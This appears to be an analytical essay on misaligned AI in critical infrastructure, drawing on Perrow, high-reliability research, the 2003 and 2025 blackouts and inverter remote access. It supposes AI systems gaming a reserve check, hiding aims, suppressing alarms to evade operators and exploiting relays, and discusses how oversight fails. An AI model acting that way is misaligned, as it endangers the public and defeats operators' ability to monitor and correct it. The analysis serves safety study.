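# Tight coupling and human oversight in AI-integrated critical infrastructure

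## The question and the terms it needs

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport and communications. Their operators have begun to give parts of the work to AI. The question is whether building an AI with the wrong aims into a power grid or a railway would give it more power to do harm, or whether the tight links between the parts of such systems, and the people who still watch over them, would keep that power small.

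Suppose a grid company trains an AI to schedule its power plants as cheaply as possible. The supply of electricity has to match demand at every moment, and a large plant can take hours to start, so the company has to decide today which plants will run tomorrow evening. It also keeps spare plants in reserve in case one breaks down. Each schedule must pass a check that the reserve is big enough, but the check only adds up the capacity of the spare plants and ignores how reliably they start. The AI learns to fill the reserve with old plants that almost never start on a cold evening, because these cost the least to hold. The resulting schedule costs less and passes the check, but it leaves the grid with hardly any working reserve on a cold evening.

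This AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues an end that its developers and operators did not intend. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes the same fault in general terms, noting that a system can meet its written objective and still violate what the operators meant by it. It also describes systems that behave well in training and then pursue a different goal in practice once conditions change. A more alarming scheduler would have an aim of its own and hide it. Unlike an ordinary bug, whose errors have no consistent direction, a misaligned scheduler pushes the same way every day, and a capable one may keep pushing after people try to correct it.

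How much damage an AI system can do depends first on what it is connected to. A grid company has office computing, used for tasks such as email and billing, and operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. A scheduler that sends commands to turbines can do more damage than one on the office side that produces a spreadsheet for an engineer to read.

### Four parts of leverage

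Leverage is how much an AI system could make happen against its operators' wishes. It has four parts, which are access, authority, reach and dependence. Access is the equipment the AI can affect, and authority is what it may do without approval. Reach is the number of sites it can affect at once. Dependence is how much the operators would lose by doing without the AI.

At first, the scheduler only gives the company a forecast each morning of the next evening's demand, and people do the rest. It has no direct access to equipment and no authority. It can still cause harm, because a forecast that runs low leads people to schedule too few plants. Among the routes to an outage across several systems, Thapa and colleagues list a corrupted forecast followed by a scheduling error and then by protective switches tripping one after another. Dependence is slight as long as the old statistical forecast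 still runs in the background. Reach can already be large if a vendor sells the same forecast to twenty grid companies.

At the next stage the AI advises, drawing up the whole schedule for an engineer to approve. The engineer keeps formal authority but in practice loses a little of it with each schedule approved unchanged, and after a year of good schedules few people will recheck the reserve plant by plant. The CSIRO review describes a similar case, in which an AI assistant at a grid operator recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The human operator is short of time, tired of alarms and lacking some of the relevant information, and accepts because the advice looks like normal procedure. In that scenario an intruder has tampered with the material the assistant draws on, but a misaligned assistant could produce the same result without an intruder. Dependence also grows at this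 stage, since engineers who no longer draw up schedules get slower at it.

Finally, the company lets the AI act by sending start and output commands directly to the plants, within limits, and revising the schedule every few minutes. The AI's access now extends into operational technology, its authority covers everything within those limits, and its reach includes every plant in the region. Dependence also rises sharply, because by now the company has probably trimmed its reserve to suit the AI's finer timing, and perhaps nobody on the night shift has ever balanced the region by hand. To switch the AI off, the company would have to find more spare plants at short notice and run them with people who are out of practice.

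The four parts can grow separately. The forecaster with twenty customers has more reach than an AI that directly controls the gates of a single dam, but far less access. Operators can also choose to limit some of the parts. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI that has deliberately narrow permissions and connections, needs human approval for its actions, and has a way to roll them back. Dependence is probably the hardest part to limit, because it builds up without anyone deciding on it, as experienced staff leave and the old software goes without maintenance.

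### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

How much damage a bad schedule does depends on the grid as well as the AI. The best-known account of why small faults in some systems grow into large accidents comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who published it in 1984 and updated it in *Normal Accidents* (1999). He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Perrow recounts in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, four things failed there. Three of them had failed before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse. Over half of the core melted, and Perrow credits a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

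Perrow calls this a system accident and traces it to two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is prone to such interactions. Perrow calls systems like an assembly line linear, because a failure in the middle of the line will not interact in a surprising way with a failure near the end. Tight coupling means there is little slack between parts, so a change in one quickly changes the others. The steps of a tightly coupled process cannot wait or change their order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those designed in. When a system has both properties, small failures combine in ways that nobody can follow, and the results spread before anybody has worked them out. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because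 such a system cannot avoid them forever, though he thinks they are rare.

The two properties vary independently, so Perrow placed systems on a four-quadrant chart. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so people can understand what has failed but cannot isolate it from the rest. A university is complex, but it is loosely coupled because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a mistaken decision.

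Perrow also concluded that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. Complex systems need local discretion, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. A system with both properties needs both arrangements at once, and he doubted that any organisation could manage it. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, gives his advice for each quarter of his chart, and the table sets it beside examples from the chart.

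| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids: centralise | Nuclear plants: centralise and decentralise at once |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines: either will work | Universities: decentralise |

Power grids are on the linear side, so on Perrow's account their problem is manageable with a strong central control room. An AI that schedules every plant in a region is a very thorough form of central control, so it would seem to suit the grid well.

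The AI may shift the grid to the right in Perrow's scheme, toward more complex interactions. In *Viewpoint*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply the scheme to AI. They argue that algorithms will increasingly interact with one another directly, that this will produce tightly coupled systems whose capacity for harm nobody can predict, and that a normal accident involving AI is only a matter of time. Their argument rests on Perrow's theory, so it is only as good as that theory. But the scheduler shows how the shift could happen. A quirk in how the AI picks reserve plants could coincide with a cold evening and a breakdown somewhere else, a combination nobody designed or foresaw. The engineers whose local knowledge might have helped them catch it no longer draw up the schedule.

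New technology does not always make systems more complex or more tightly coupled. Perrow points out that the jet engine has simpler interactions than the piston engine it replaced, and that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. He thinks most systems become more linear over time if their designers can manage it.

### The high-reliability reply

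Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in the United States studied the same kind of hazard and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They looked at organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious failures, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grid management. They attributed this record to habits that an organisation can learn: technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, a high priority on safety, and a readiness to let the people on the spot depart from the rules in a crisis. If they are right, Perrow's dilemma has a practical solution, and good operators can run a tightly coupled system safely for decades.

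Electricity later became a central case for this school. In *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004) used California's restructured power sector to study how service stays reliable when no single organisation is in command and many of those involved have competing goals. Schulman and Roe's later book, *High Reliability Management*, is about the professionals who keep such services going through peak demand and periods of stress. If skilled people in control rooms are what keeps the grid reliable, then an AI scheduler that takes over their work may remove what made the grid safe enough to automate.

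Perrow was not persuaded. In his encyclopedia entry he cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who used both theories to examine accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability account inadequate. But in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues noted that Sagan's near misses can be read as evidence of either luck or strong defences, and that neither theory provides a way to decide between the two readings.

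Leveson and colleagues' larger complaint is that both camps define coupling and complexity too loosely for either to be proved wrong. They observe that industries in the most dangerous quarter of Perrow's chart often have good records: no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, and commercial aircraft rarely crash. Mining and manufacturing, which he places lower on the chart, are far more dangerous than their position suggests. This part of the criticism is weaker than it looks, because Perrow's claim covers only system accidents and he attributes the accidents in mines and factories to ordinary component failures. Leveson and colleagues also offer chemical plants as a counterexample from manufacturing, but Perrow himself classes these as complex and tightly coupled.

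A more serious problem for Perrow is his admission, in a footnote, that he may have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, his chart is partly based on what it is supposed to explain. The high-reliability camp has a similar problem. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, with separate sectors, controlled handovers and enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. Its good record is therefore weak evidence of what skilled people can do in a tightly coupled system.

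Leveson and colleagues conclude that one should examine the design of a particular system and ignore its industry. They also want engineers to distinguish kinds of coupling, such as in time, control and data. This seems right, and it matters for AI because a misaligned controller may be able to do far more harm at a water company with an hour's supply in its tanks than at one with identical pumps and a day's supply.

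### Why coupling could limit an AI's power, and why it could add to it

The case that coupling limits the danger begins with speed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tightly coupled systems respond quickly to disturbances. Engineers have long used that speed for protection through interlocks, which are simple, separate mechanisms that stop equipment at a fixed limit whatever the main controller commands. An interlock shuts down a turbine that spins too fast, whether a person, a fault or a misaligned AI caused the overspeed. Perrow worried that every added safeguard makes a system more complex and so allows new kinds of accident. Dulac and colleagues accept this for redundancy, which means adding duplicate equipment or extra safety devices. They cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium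 added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But they count interlocks and looser coupling among the measures that can make a system safer without adding such complexity.

Another reason for hope is that an AI may depend on what it would damage, though this restrains only a system that takes its own survival into account. Its computers need electricity and cooling, and may need people to maintain them, so an AI that brought down the grid could shut itself down. The scheduler with the worthless reserve doesn't consider its own survival, and it may run in a data centre on a different grid.

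The same speed can also spread harm, because a wrong command in a tightly coupled system reaches neighbouring parts before anyone has understood it. Thapa and colleagues argue that AI makes this worse, because failures that pass between physical systems take hours and leave operators time to respond, while failures that pass through software can move at the speed of automation. This overstates the contrast, since large blackouts have spread in minutes or seconds without any AI. They are more convincing when they argue that companies sharing one AI model can all go wrong together, which engineers call common-mode failure, and that protective systems using AI can reinforce a disturbance when several of them react to one another. An interlock avoids this last problem because it is too simple to react to anything except its own limit.

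An organisation can also become coupled to its AI. In Perrow's terms, dependence is a shortage of slack. If the AI is the only method of balancing the grid, switching it off stops the service. The remedy is manual fallback, meaning the staff, skill, equipment and procedures to run the service without its automation. A company that has kept these can switch off the AI when it only suspects a problem, whereas a company that has lost them needs to be nearly certain first and may not have time to wait.

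### Intervention time

Both arguments come down to a race between the harm and the people who might stop it. Intervention time is the time that a person needs to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act. Operators can limit harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time in which the harm spreads.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe the failure in nearly these terms, as a mismatch where harm arrives before a person can understand and react. The CSIRO review proposes a similar measure for infrastructure, the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its effective containment, and criticises AI-security research for concentrating on detector accuracy. This time includes the steps staff take to check that an alarm is real, escalate it, get approval and confirm that the danger is over, so a fast detector would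 still fail if nobody knew how to act on its alarms.

In its advisory role, the scheduler issues a plan at noon for a peak at six. An engineer spends an hour phoning the reserve plants and learns that three of them cannot start. Getting a decision takes another hour, and the gas plant ordered as a replacement needs three hours, so it is ready an hour before the peak. If the scheduler instead sends commands every few minutes, nobody discovers that the reserve plants cannot start until another plant breaks down. The grid may then have seconds before automatic protection starts to disconnect customers, which is too little time for the same engineer to help.

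The engineer needs independent information as well as time. If the control room screen takes its reserve figure from the AI's own list, watching it for six hours won't reveal an error in that list, but the phone calls can. At Three Mile Island, trained operators were present and busy for about two hours while their instruments gave misleading readings. The engineer also needs working controls. An order to the gas plant achieves little if it has to pass through the scheduler, or if the scheduler reverses it five minutes later.

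A person commonly supervises an AI system in one of two ways. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system run and can stop it. The AI has to wait for a human in the loop, so it cannot act faster than its supervisor, and the main weakness is the quality of the approval. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve what the computer has already determined may provide only a "veneer of human oversight". They think the arrangement can work, but they want a substantive argument, for each system, that the person's judgement makes a real difference. With a human on the loop, oversight depends on the inequality above. Manheim and Homewood give fuel injection in a car engine as an example of a process too fast for any supervisor, where engineers set strict limits in advance and let the controller work inside them. They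 consider the ability to detect failures necessary for every kind of oversight, including the kinds that some laws now require.

### How thin the direct evidence is

No misaligned AI is known to have caused a large infrastructure failure, and research on how one might spread through infrastructure is sparse. The CSIRO review, a preprint of August 2026, gives some idea of how sparse it is. The review searched academic databases and grey literature for work from January 2015 to January 2026, screened 250 records and kept 226. It coded each source against fifty questions, ten for each of five dimensions of risk, and a source could count towards several dimensions.

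| Dimension | What it covers | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New means of attack and defence that AI provides | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Compromise through data, models and suppliers | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | Spread of failures between connected systems | 23 |
| Control authority | Loss of effective human control | 40 |
| Response capacity | Ability of organisations to detect, contain and recover | 35 |

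Only about one source in ten deals with failures spreading between systems, which is where tight coupling would have its effect. Thapa and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing such cascades and confirming that AI contributed to them. They caution that the counts measure what researchers have written about, not how often anything happens. The selection also favours work on attackers. Because the review is about security, it covers safety failures only where they overlap with matters such as misuse, compromise or loss of operational control, and it leaves out discussions of AI risk that name no concrete route to infrastructure. Some work on misaligned systems was probably excluded as a result.

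The evidence therefore has to come from events that involve only part of the problem. Grids have collapsed with no AI involved, shared software has failed without malicious intent, and companies have had to operate manually after an attack. Grid collapses show most clearly how fast a failure unfolds, because investigators can often reconstruct them almost second by second.

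## Two blackouts: North America in 2003 and Iberia in 2025

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal did. In both blackouts, conditions worsened slowly for about two hours, and then the grid collapsed too fast for anyone to stop it by hand. Neither involved a misaligned AI, but this pattern makes them a useful guide to how much time someone supervising an AI on the grid would have and what they would need to know.

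### How a failure cascades through a grid

Grid operators have little control over the route electricity takes. Current spreads over every connected path between power stations and customers, with more on the paths that resist it least. When a line goes out of service, its share of the power shifts immediately to the others. This description, and most of the 2003 timeline below, comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

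Those lines then run hotter. An overhead line sags as the hot metal expands, and if it sags too close to a tree, current jumps the gap and causes a short circuit. Relays, automatic devices that monitor a line or a power station, respond to a dangerous reading by opening a switch. Engineers then say the equipment has tripped. This may save the line from damage, but the power the line was carrying moves to neighbouring lines, and some of those may trip in turn.

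Disturbances can also spread through changes in frequency and voltage. Frequency, nominally 60 cycles per second in North America, falls when customers draw more power than power stations supply and rises when they draw less. Large deviations can damage turbine blades. If the frequency falls very low, relays disconnect whole blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid, a measure called load shedding.

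Voltage depends on reactive power, the energy that goes into the electric and magnetic fields around equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it, which mattered in Spain.

Operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of its most important line or power station. After such a loss, the North American rules of 2003 gave them at most thirty minutes to restore that safety margin. In effect, the rule depended on operators normally being able to intervene within that time.

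### 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) monitored a wider region and was responsible for spotting dangers that a single utility might miss.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's computer model of the grid stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generating unit on Lake Erie, trips |
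| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails as well |
| 15:05 | The first of three major FirstEnergy lines trips |
| 15:39 | Lower-voltage lines in northern Ohio begin to fail |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line trips and the cascade begins |
| 16:10:36 | Lines in Michigan trip and Ohio starts to separate from Pennsylvania |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
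| 16:12 | The affected area has broken up into electrical islands |

Operators rely on alarms to alert them when a line trips or a voltage leaves its limits, so a grid with no working alarms looks to them much like a grid with no problems. FirstEnergy had nothing to warn its staff that the alarm software had failed. The rest of the control system still collected valid readings and could switch equipment, so operators could have searched the screens one by one if they had known about the fault. The system automatically paged an engineer, so the IT staff knew that servers were failing, but for over an hour nobody in the control room realized that the computers were not working properly.

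People outside FirstEnergy could see parts of the problem. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, telephoned about a high-voltage line that had tripped and reconnected itself five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it. More calls followed over the next hour and a half. The task force found that FirstEnergy's operators used the outdated information on their screens to discount these independent reports.

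MISO could have provided a second check, but its own software was not working for an unrelated reason. The software used measurements from across the region to work out the state of the whole grid and test what would happen if another line failed. At 12:15 it produced a bad result because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off the automatic run, which normally took place every five minutes, and corrected the error. He then forgot to switch the automatic run back on before going to lunch.

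Someone noticed the problem at about 14:40, but by then the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and tripped. MISO's software still counted the line as in service, so the calculation failed again. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly said the line was working, and nobody phoned to check until 15:29. The software returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

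The task force modelled the grid and found that losing the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant effect on power flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. The loss mattered only because it stopped MISO's software from working. This is what Perrow called interactive complexity, and software introduced it into a kind of system he had classed as linear. This lends some support to the worry that adding AI to a grid could make its failures harder to understand.

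From 15:05, FirstEnergy's grid was no longer certain to survive another loss. The task force's simulations showed that some further failures would now load lines beyond their emergency ratings, and that this would not have happened with Eastlake 5 running. FirstEnergy did not run such a test after Eastlake 5 tripped or after the line did, partly because its staff did not know that the line was out. If they had known, the thirty-minute rule would have required them to restore the margin by 15:35, half an hour before the cascade began.

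According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. But at the time, the operators would have had to cut power to part of a city with no alarm to justify the decision, on an afternoon that FirstEnergy's staff considered fairly normal for a day of high demand.

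The loss of Sammis-Star closed the high-voltage route from eastern into northern Ohio. It also put unsustainable loads on lines in adjacent areas, as described in EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*. More lines tripped over the next few minutes, and most of the break-up happened in the nine seconds between 16:10:36 and 16:10:45. The blackout interrupted 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and U.S. cost estimates ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

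In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which set the industry's reliability standards, attributed the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and refused to accept "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. This seems fair, since FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines and did not routinely test whether its grid could survive another loss. Organisational decisions also made the software failure dangerous. The alarm program had no authority to operate switches, but FirstEnergy depended on it and had nothing to take its place.

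### 28 April 2025

In Spain the voltage was too high, and the operators were already dealing with an unstable grid when the final collapse began. An expert panel investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and its findings appear in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Voltages on the 400-kilovolt network began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 but stayed within the permitted range. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and this higher limit left little margin before power stations would start to disconnect themselves.

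After noon the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between regions. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* dates the second to between 12:19 and 12:22 and describes it as a swing across the continental grid. Following an agreed procedure, Spanish and French operators reduced the flow of power to France, switched on extra lines within Spain and changed the settings of the direct-current link between the two countries. The oscillations died down, but the lines were now carrying less power. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raised the voltage.

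Spain had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and could only reconnect them manually. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. The operators did not have time to connect the rest.

Power stations also did too little to limit the voltage. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that reduced its output also absorbed less, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. pv magazine's summary of the final report adds that the operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power control they needed and what the power stations supplied. They could see the voltage,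 but not how much reactive power the stations would absorb if it rose.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the Iberian grid loses step with the rest of Europe |
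| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting power to France |
| 12:33:30 | Voltage on the peninsula reaches zero |

The last of these times comes from a Spanish government committee's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), and the others come from the expert panel. By 12:33:18, Spain had lost 2.5 gigawatts of generation, including smaller losses. Each plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others and caused more to trip.

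Automatic load shedding began in Spain and Portugal as the frequency fell, but it could not stop the collapse because it is designed to correct a shortage of generation, and the underlying problem was excessive voltage. It may have briefly raised the voltage further, since disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines. ENTSO-E now recommends modernising these emergency schemes to deal with rapid changes in voltage.

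The high voltage brought down two national grids unusually fast, and it did not last long enough to count officially as a voltage violation. Under the European system for classifying incidents, high voltage is a violation only if it lasts more than thirty seconds. Spain's voltage was more than 10 percent above its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to the extract from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

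Restoring supply took until early the next morning. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators rely on a few that can start without it, which is called a black start. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts later, while Portugal began with black starts at two power stations. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first attempts failed, but that Spain had eight separate areas running again by 15:30. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00.

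Investigators and companies disagreed about who was to blame. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that reactors are unsuited to fast voltage changes and could not compensate for power stations that failed to control voltage as the rules required. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The expert panel found no single cause and listed both the manually operated reactors and the power stations' performance among the contributing factors.

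### Did AI fail to give a warning?

In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (September 2026), Xiao, Wu and colleagues claim that the Iberian grid made extensive use of AI and that systems designed for forecasting and stability support gave no early warning. They attribute this partly to objectives that gave too little weight to stability. If that were true, the blackout would resemble the case of the imaginary scheduler with its worthless reserve, and would be the closest thing yet to a large infrastructure failure caused by a misaligned AI.

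The official findings do not support the claim. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists the causes as oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how plants regulated voltage, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections and uneven capabilities for stabilising the grid. Neither that summary nor the panel's presentations of its two reports mention an AI system.

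Xiao and colleagues also provide very little evidence. They do not identify the AI systems or their operators. For the blackout, they cite an article about its effects on Portugal's health service, an engineering article about blackouts and a market research note dated a week after the event. They describe the trigger as a loss of about 15 gigawatts within five seconds, whereas the expert panel traces the cascade to much smaller, earlier losses.

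Grid operators may well have used machine learning that day, for example to forecast wind and solar output, even though official accounts do not mention it. But nobody has shown that such a tool should have given a warning and failed to.

### Protection as a limit and an amplifier

Automatic protection did much to contain the damage in Spain. Relays disconnected equipment before the voltage could destroy it, which is presumably one reason operators could restore the whole grid within a day. Opening the lines to France also stopped the collapse near the border. A small area of south-western France had brief disruptions, and ENTSO-E found no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe.

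The same kind of protection spread the failure inside Spain. When the transformer near Granada tripped at 12:32:57, the adjacent 400-kilovolt network was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the upper limit of either country. The voltage may have been too high on the other side of the transformer. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes that rapid changes on the 400-kilovolt network caused excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side, where protection then disconnected equipment. But the expert panel found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. According to Power Magazine, several seem to have been the manufacturer's defaults. Repeating a default setting at many sites can cause a common-mode failure, in which they all fail for the same reason.

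The 2025 blackout weakens the argument that an interlock is too simple to take part in a chain reaction. In Spain, simple devices took part in one because each disconnection changed the voltage that the next device was measuring. The devices needed no intelligence and no direct link to one another. They remain valuable, but engineers have to choose each device's limits with the whole grid in mind, as well as the machine it protects.

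A misaligned AI that managed voltage could not override separate relays, so it could not use high voltage to wreck a transformer behind a properly set relay. But on a day when the margin was thin, it might be able to cause a blackout just by letting the voltage drift towards the limit, because the relays would then disconnect equipment.

### What a supervisor would have to work with

The slow phases of the two events were about the same length. In Ohio, an hour and 52 minutes passed between the failure of the alarms and the loss of the Sammis-Star line. In Spain, the voltage varied for about two hours before the incident proper began at 12:32. The fast phase in North America lasted about six minutes, with most of the break-up happening in nine seconds. In Iberia it lasted 33 seconds, counting from the trip of the transformer near Granada.

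No human in the loop would have helped in those 33 seconds. An engineering professor quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that manual decisions about the reactors, and manual switching, were too slow for the speed of the event. A person watching an AI would also be too slow if its mistake only became visible at that stage. As with fuel injection, only automatic limits set in advance would be fast enough.

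The slow phase is more encouraging. Two hours is plenty of time for operators who know what is happening, and FirstEnergy's operators were present, with working controls, throughout. They failed because they were wrong about the state of the grid. Spain's operators were better informed but had a harder problem, since the procedure that calmed the oscillations also reduced the voltage margin. Someone supervising an AI could have the same difficulty. If the AI responded sensibly to one danger while making another worse, the supervisor would have trouble telling a genuine trade-off from a bad objective.

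These two cases probably make human operators look less effective than they are. Investigators write long reports about slow problems that become blackouts, while problems that operators fix within half an hour get little attention. The task force says operators can usually contain a local problem if they deal with it quickly. So the two blackouts are good evidence of how supervision can fail, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

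The blackouts suggest that an AI could be dangerous well before anyone lets it control equipment. Suppose FirstEnergy had used an AI to decide which readings deserved an operator's attention, and the AI had learned to suppress warnings because its developers had rewarded it for fewer alarms. It could have left operators uninformed for an hour, as they were in 2003, without being able to operate any switches. Harm would still have required a serious fault for the AI to hide, and on most afternoons there would not have been one.

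An AI that showed operators only the harmless warnings would be harder to catch than the alarm software that failed in 2003. That software crashed and left clues, including consoles that stopped working and a long absence of alarms. An automatic check that the program was running could have revealed the crash, but an AI that kept running would pass that check. To catch it, operators would need some readings that did not come through the AI, and they would have to take it seriously when a neighbouring utility phoned with information that contradicted their screens.

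## Solar, batteries and chargers controlled from a few platforms

The solar plants that tripped in Spain in April 2025 each reacted to conditions at their own grid connection, not to a shared command. But manufacturers and energy companies can now send commands to very large numbers of small devices at once, including rooftop solar systems, home batteries, car chargers and heat pumps. An AI that issued those commands could affect as much power as several large power stations produce.

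### How household devices came under remote control

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current that the grid uses. The inverter also handles the system's communications, sending data over the household's internet connection or a SIM card to the manufacturer's cloud service. The owner can follow the results in an app. This description comes from *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study that SolarPower Europe, the European solar industry's trade association, commissioned from the consultancy DNV.

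Remote access spread largely because it was convenient. Manufacturers use it to diagnose faults, close security holes and add features, and some limit the warranty if the inverter stays offline. Installers use it for maintenance, and smart-home companies often get full control so they can adjust when a household uses power. Grid operators usually have no direct access to small installations.

Other companies, called aggregators, combine many small devices into a "virtual power plant" that they can run almost like a single power station. An aggregator might charge thousands of batteries at midday, when solar power is cheap, and discharge them during the evening peak. Grid operators increasingly rely on batteries and heat pumps in this way to cope with variable wind and solar output, according to *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025).

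To do this well, an aggregator has to forecast sunshine, demand and prices, and then decide which devices should run. Both tasks suit machine learning. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes trading software that can turn news and forecasts into orders, place them on short-term electricity markets without human involvement, and improve its bidding by trial and error. An AI that also dispatched the batteries would control equipment directly and largely on its own, since no employee could approve thousands of charging schedules every few minutes.

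Coordinated control also benefits the grid. *Coordinated Fast Frequency Response from Electric Vehicles, Data Centers, and Battery Energy* (Tao and Gadh, 2025) simulated car fleets, data centres and batteries responding together to a disturbance on a standard test grid. The lowest frequency after the disturbance was up to 0.2 hertz higher than when only one type of device responded. That help has to arrive within seconds, so requiring a person to approve each action would remove most of its value.

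### How much one manufacturer can reach

Europe had about 337 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024, 65 percent of it on roofs. No public register shows how much of this uses each manufacturer's inverters, so DNV estimated the shares from shipments. The table lists the estimated capacity for the seven largest suppliers and the 70 percent of it that DNV assumed each manufacturer could reach remotely.

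| Manufacturer | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 (GW) | 70 percent of shipments (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 114 | 80 |
| Sungrow | 54 | 38 |
| SMA | 30 | 21 |
| SolarEdge | 25 | 18 |
| GoodWe | 17 | 12 |
| Fronius | 17 | 12 |
| Growatt | 13 | 9 |

DNV concluded that seven manufacturers could each manipulate more than 10 gigawatts and that 13 could each manipulate more than 5. Its published shipment figures give six and 12, but the difference hardly affects the argument, because even the seventh company on the list could manipulate as much capacity as several large nuclear reactors have.

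These figures probably overstate what a manufacturer could switch off at a given moment. Solar panels produce nothing at night and rarely reach their full rating by day. Manufacturers also tend to lose direct access to large solar farms once the farms are in service, although they still supply software updates. DNV assumed that anyone with remote access had full control because its assessors often found no restrictions, but it acknowledged that many brands do restrict access. On the other hand, DNV thinks over 90 percent of small installations are actually online, and its figures exclude car chargers and heat pumps.

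DNV also simulated the European grid and concluded that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts could have "significant implications for Europe's power grid". More than a dozen manufacturers control well over that amount. The public version of the SolarPower Europe study omits the detailed scenarios and results for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check how the threshold depends on location, time of day or kind of disturbance. As a solar trade association, SolarPower Europe has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of solar power, but the limits it recommends on remote control from outside the EU could help European manufacturers against their Chinese competitors.

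In one of DNV's scenarios, which resembles the case of a misaligned AI, someone uses a manufacturer's legitimate access against the grid. DNV gave this scenario the highest score for impact and ease but the lowest for likelihood, because it was considering a manufacturer that cooperates with a hostile state. A misaligned AI on the manufacturer's platform would have the same access without any international conflict. Passwords and firewalls would do little to stop it, because it would already have permission to send commands.

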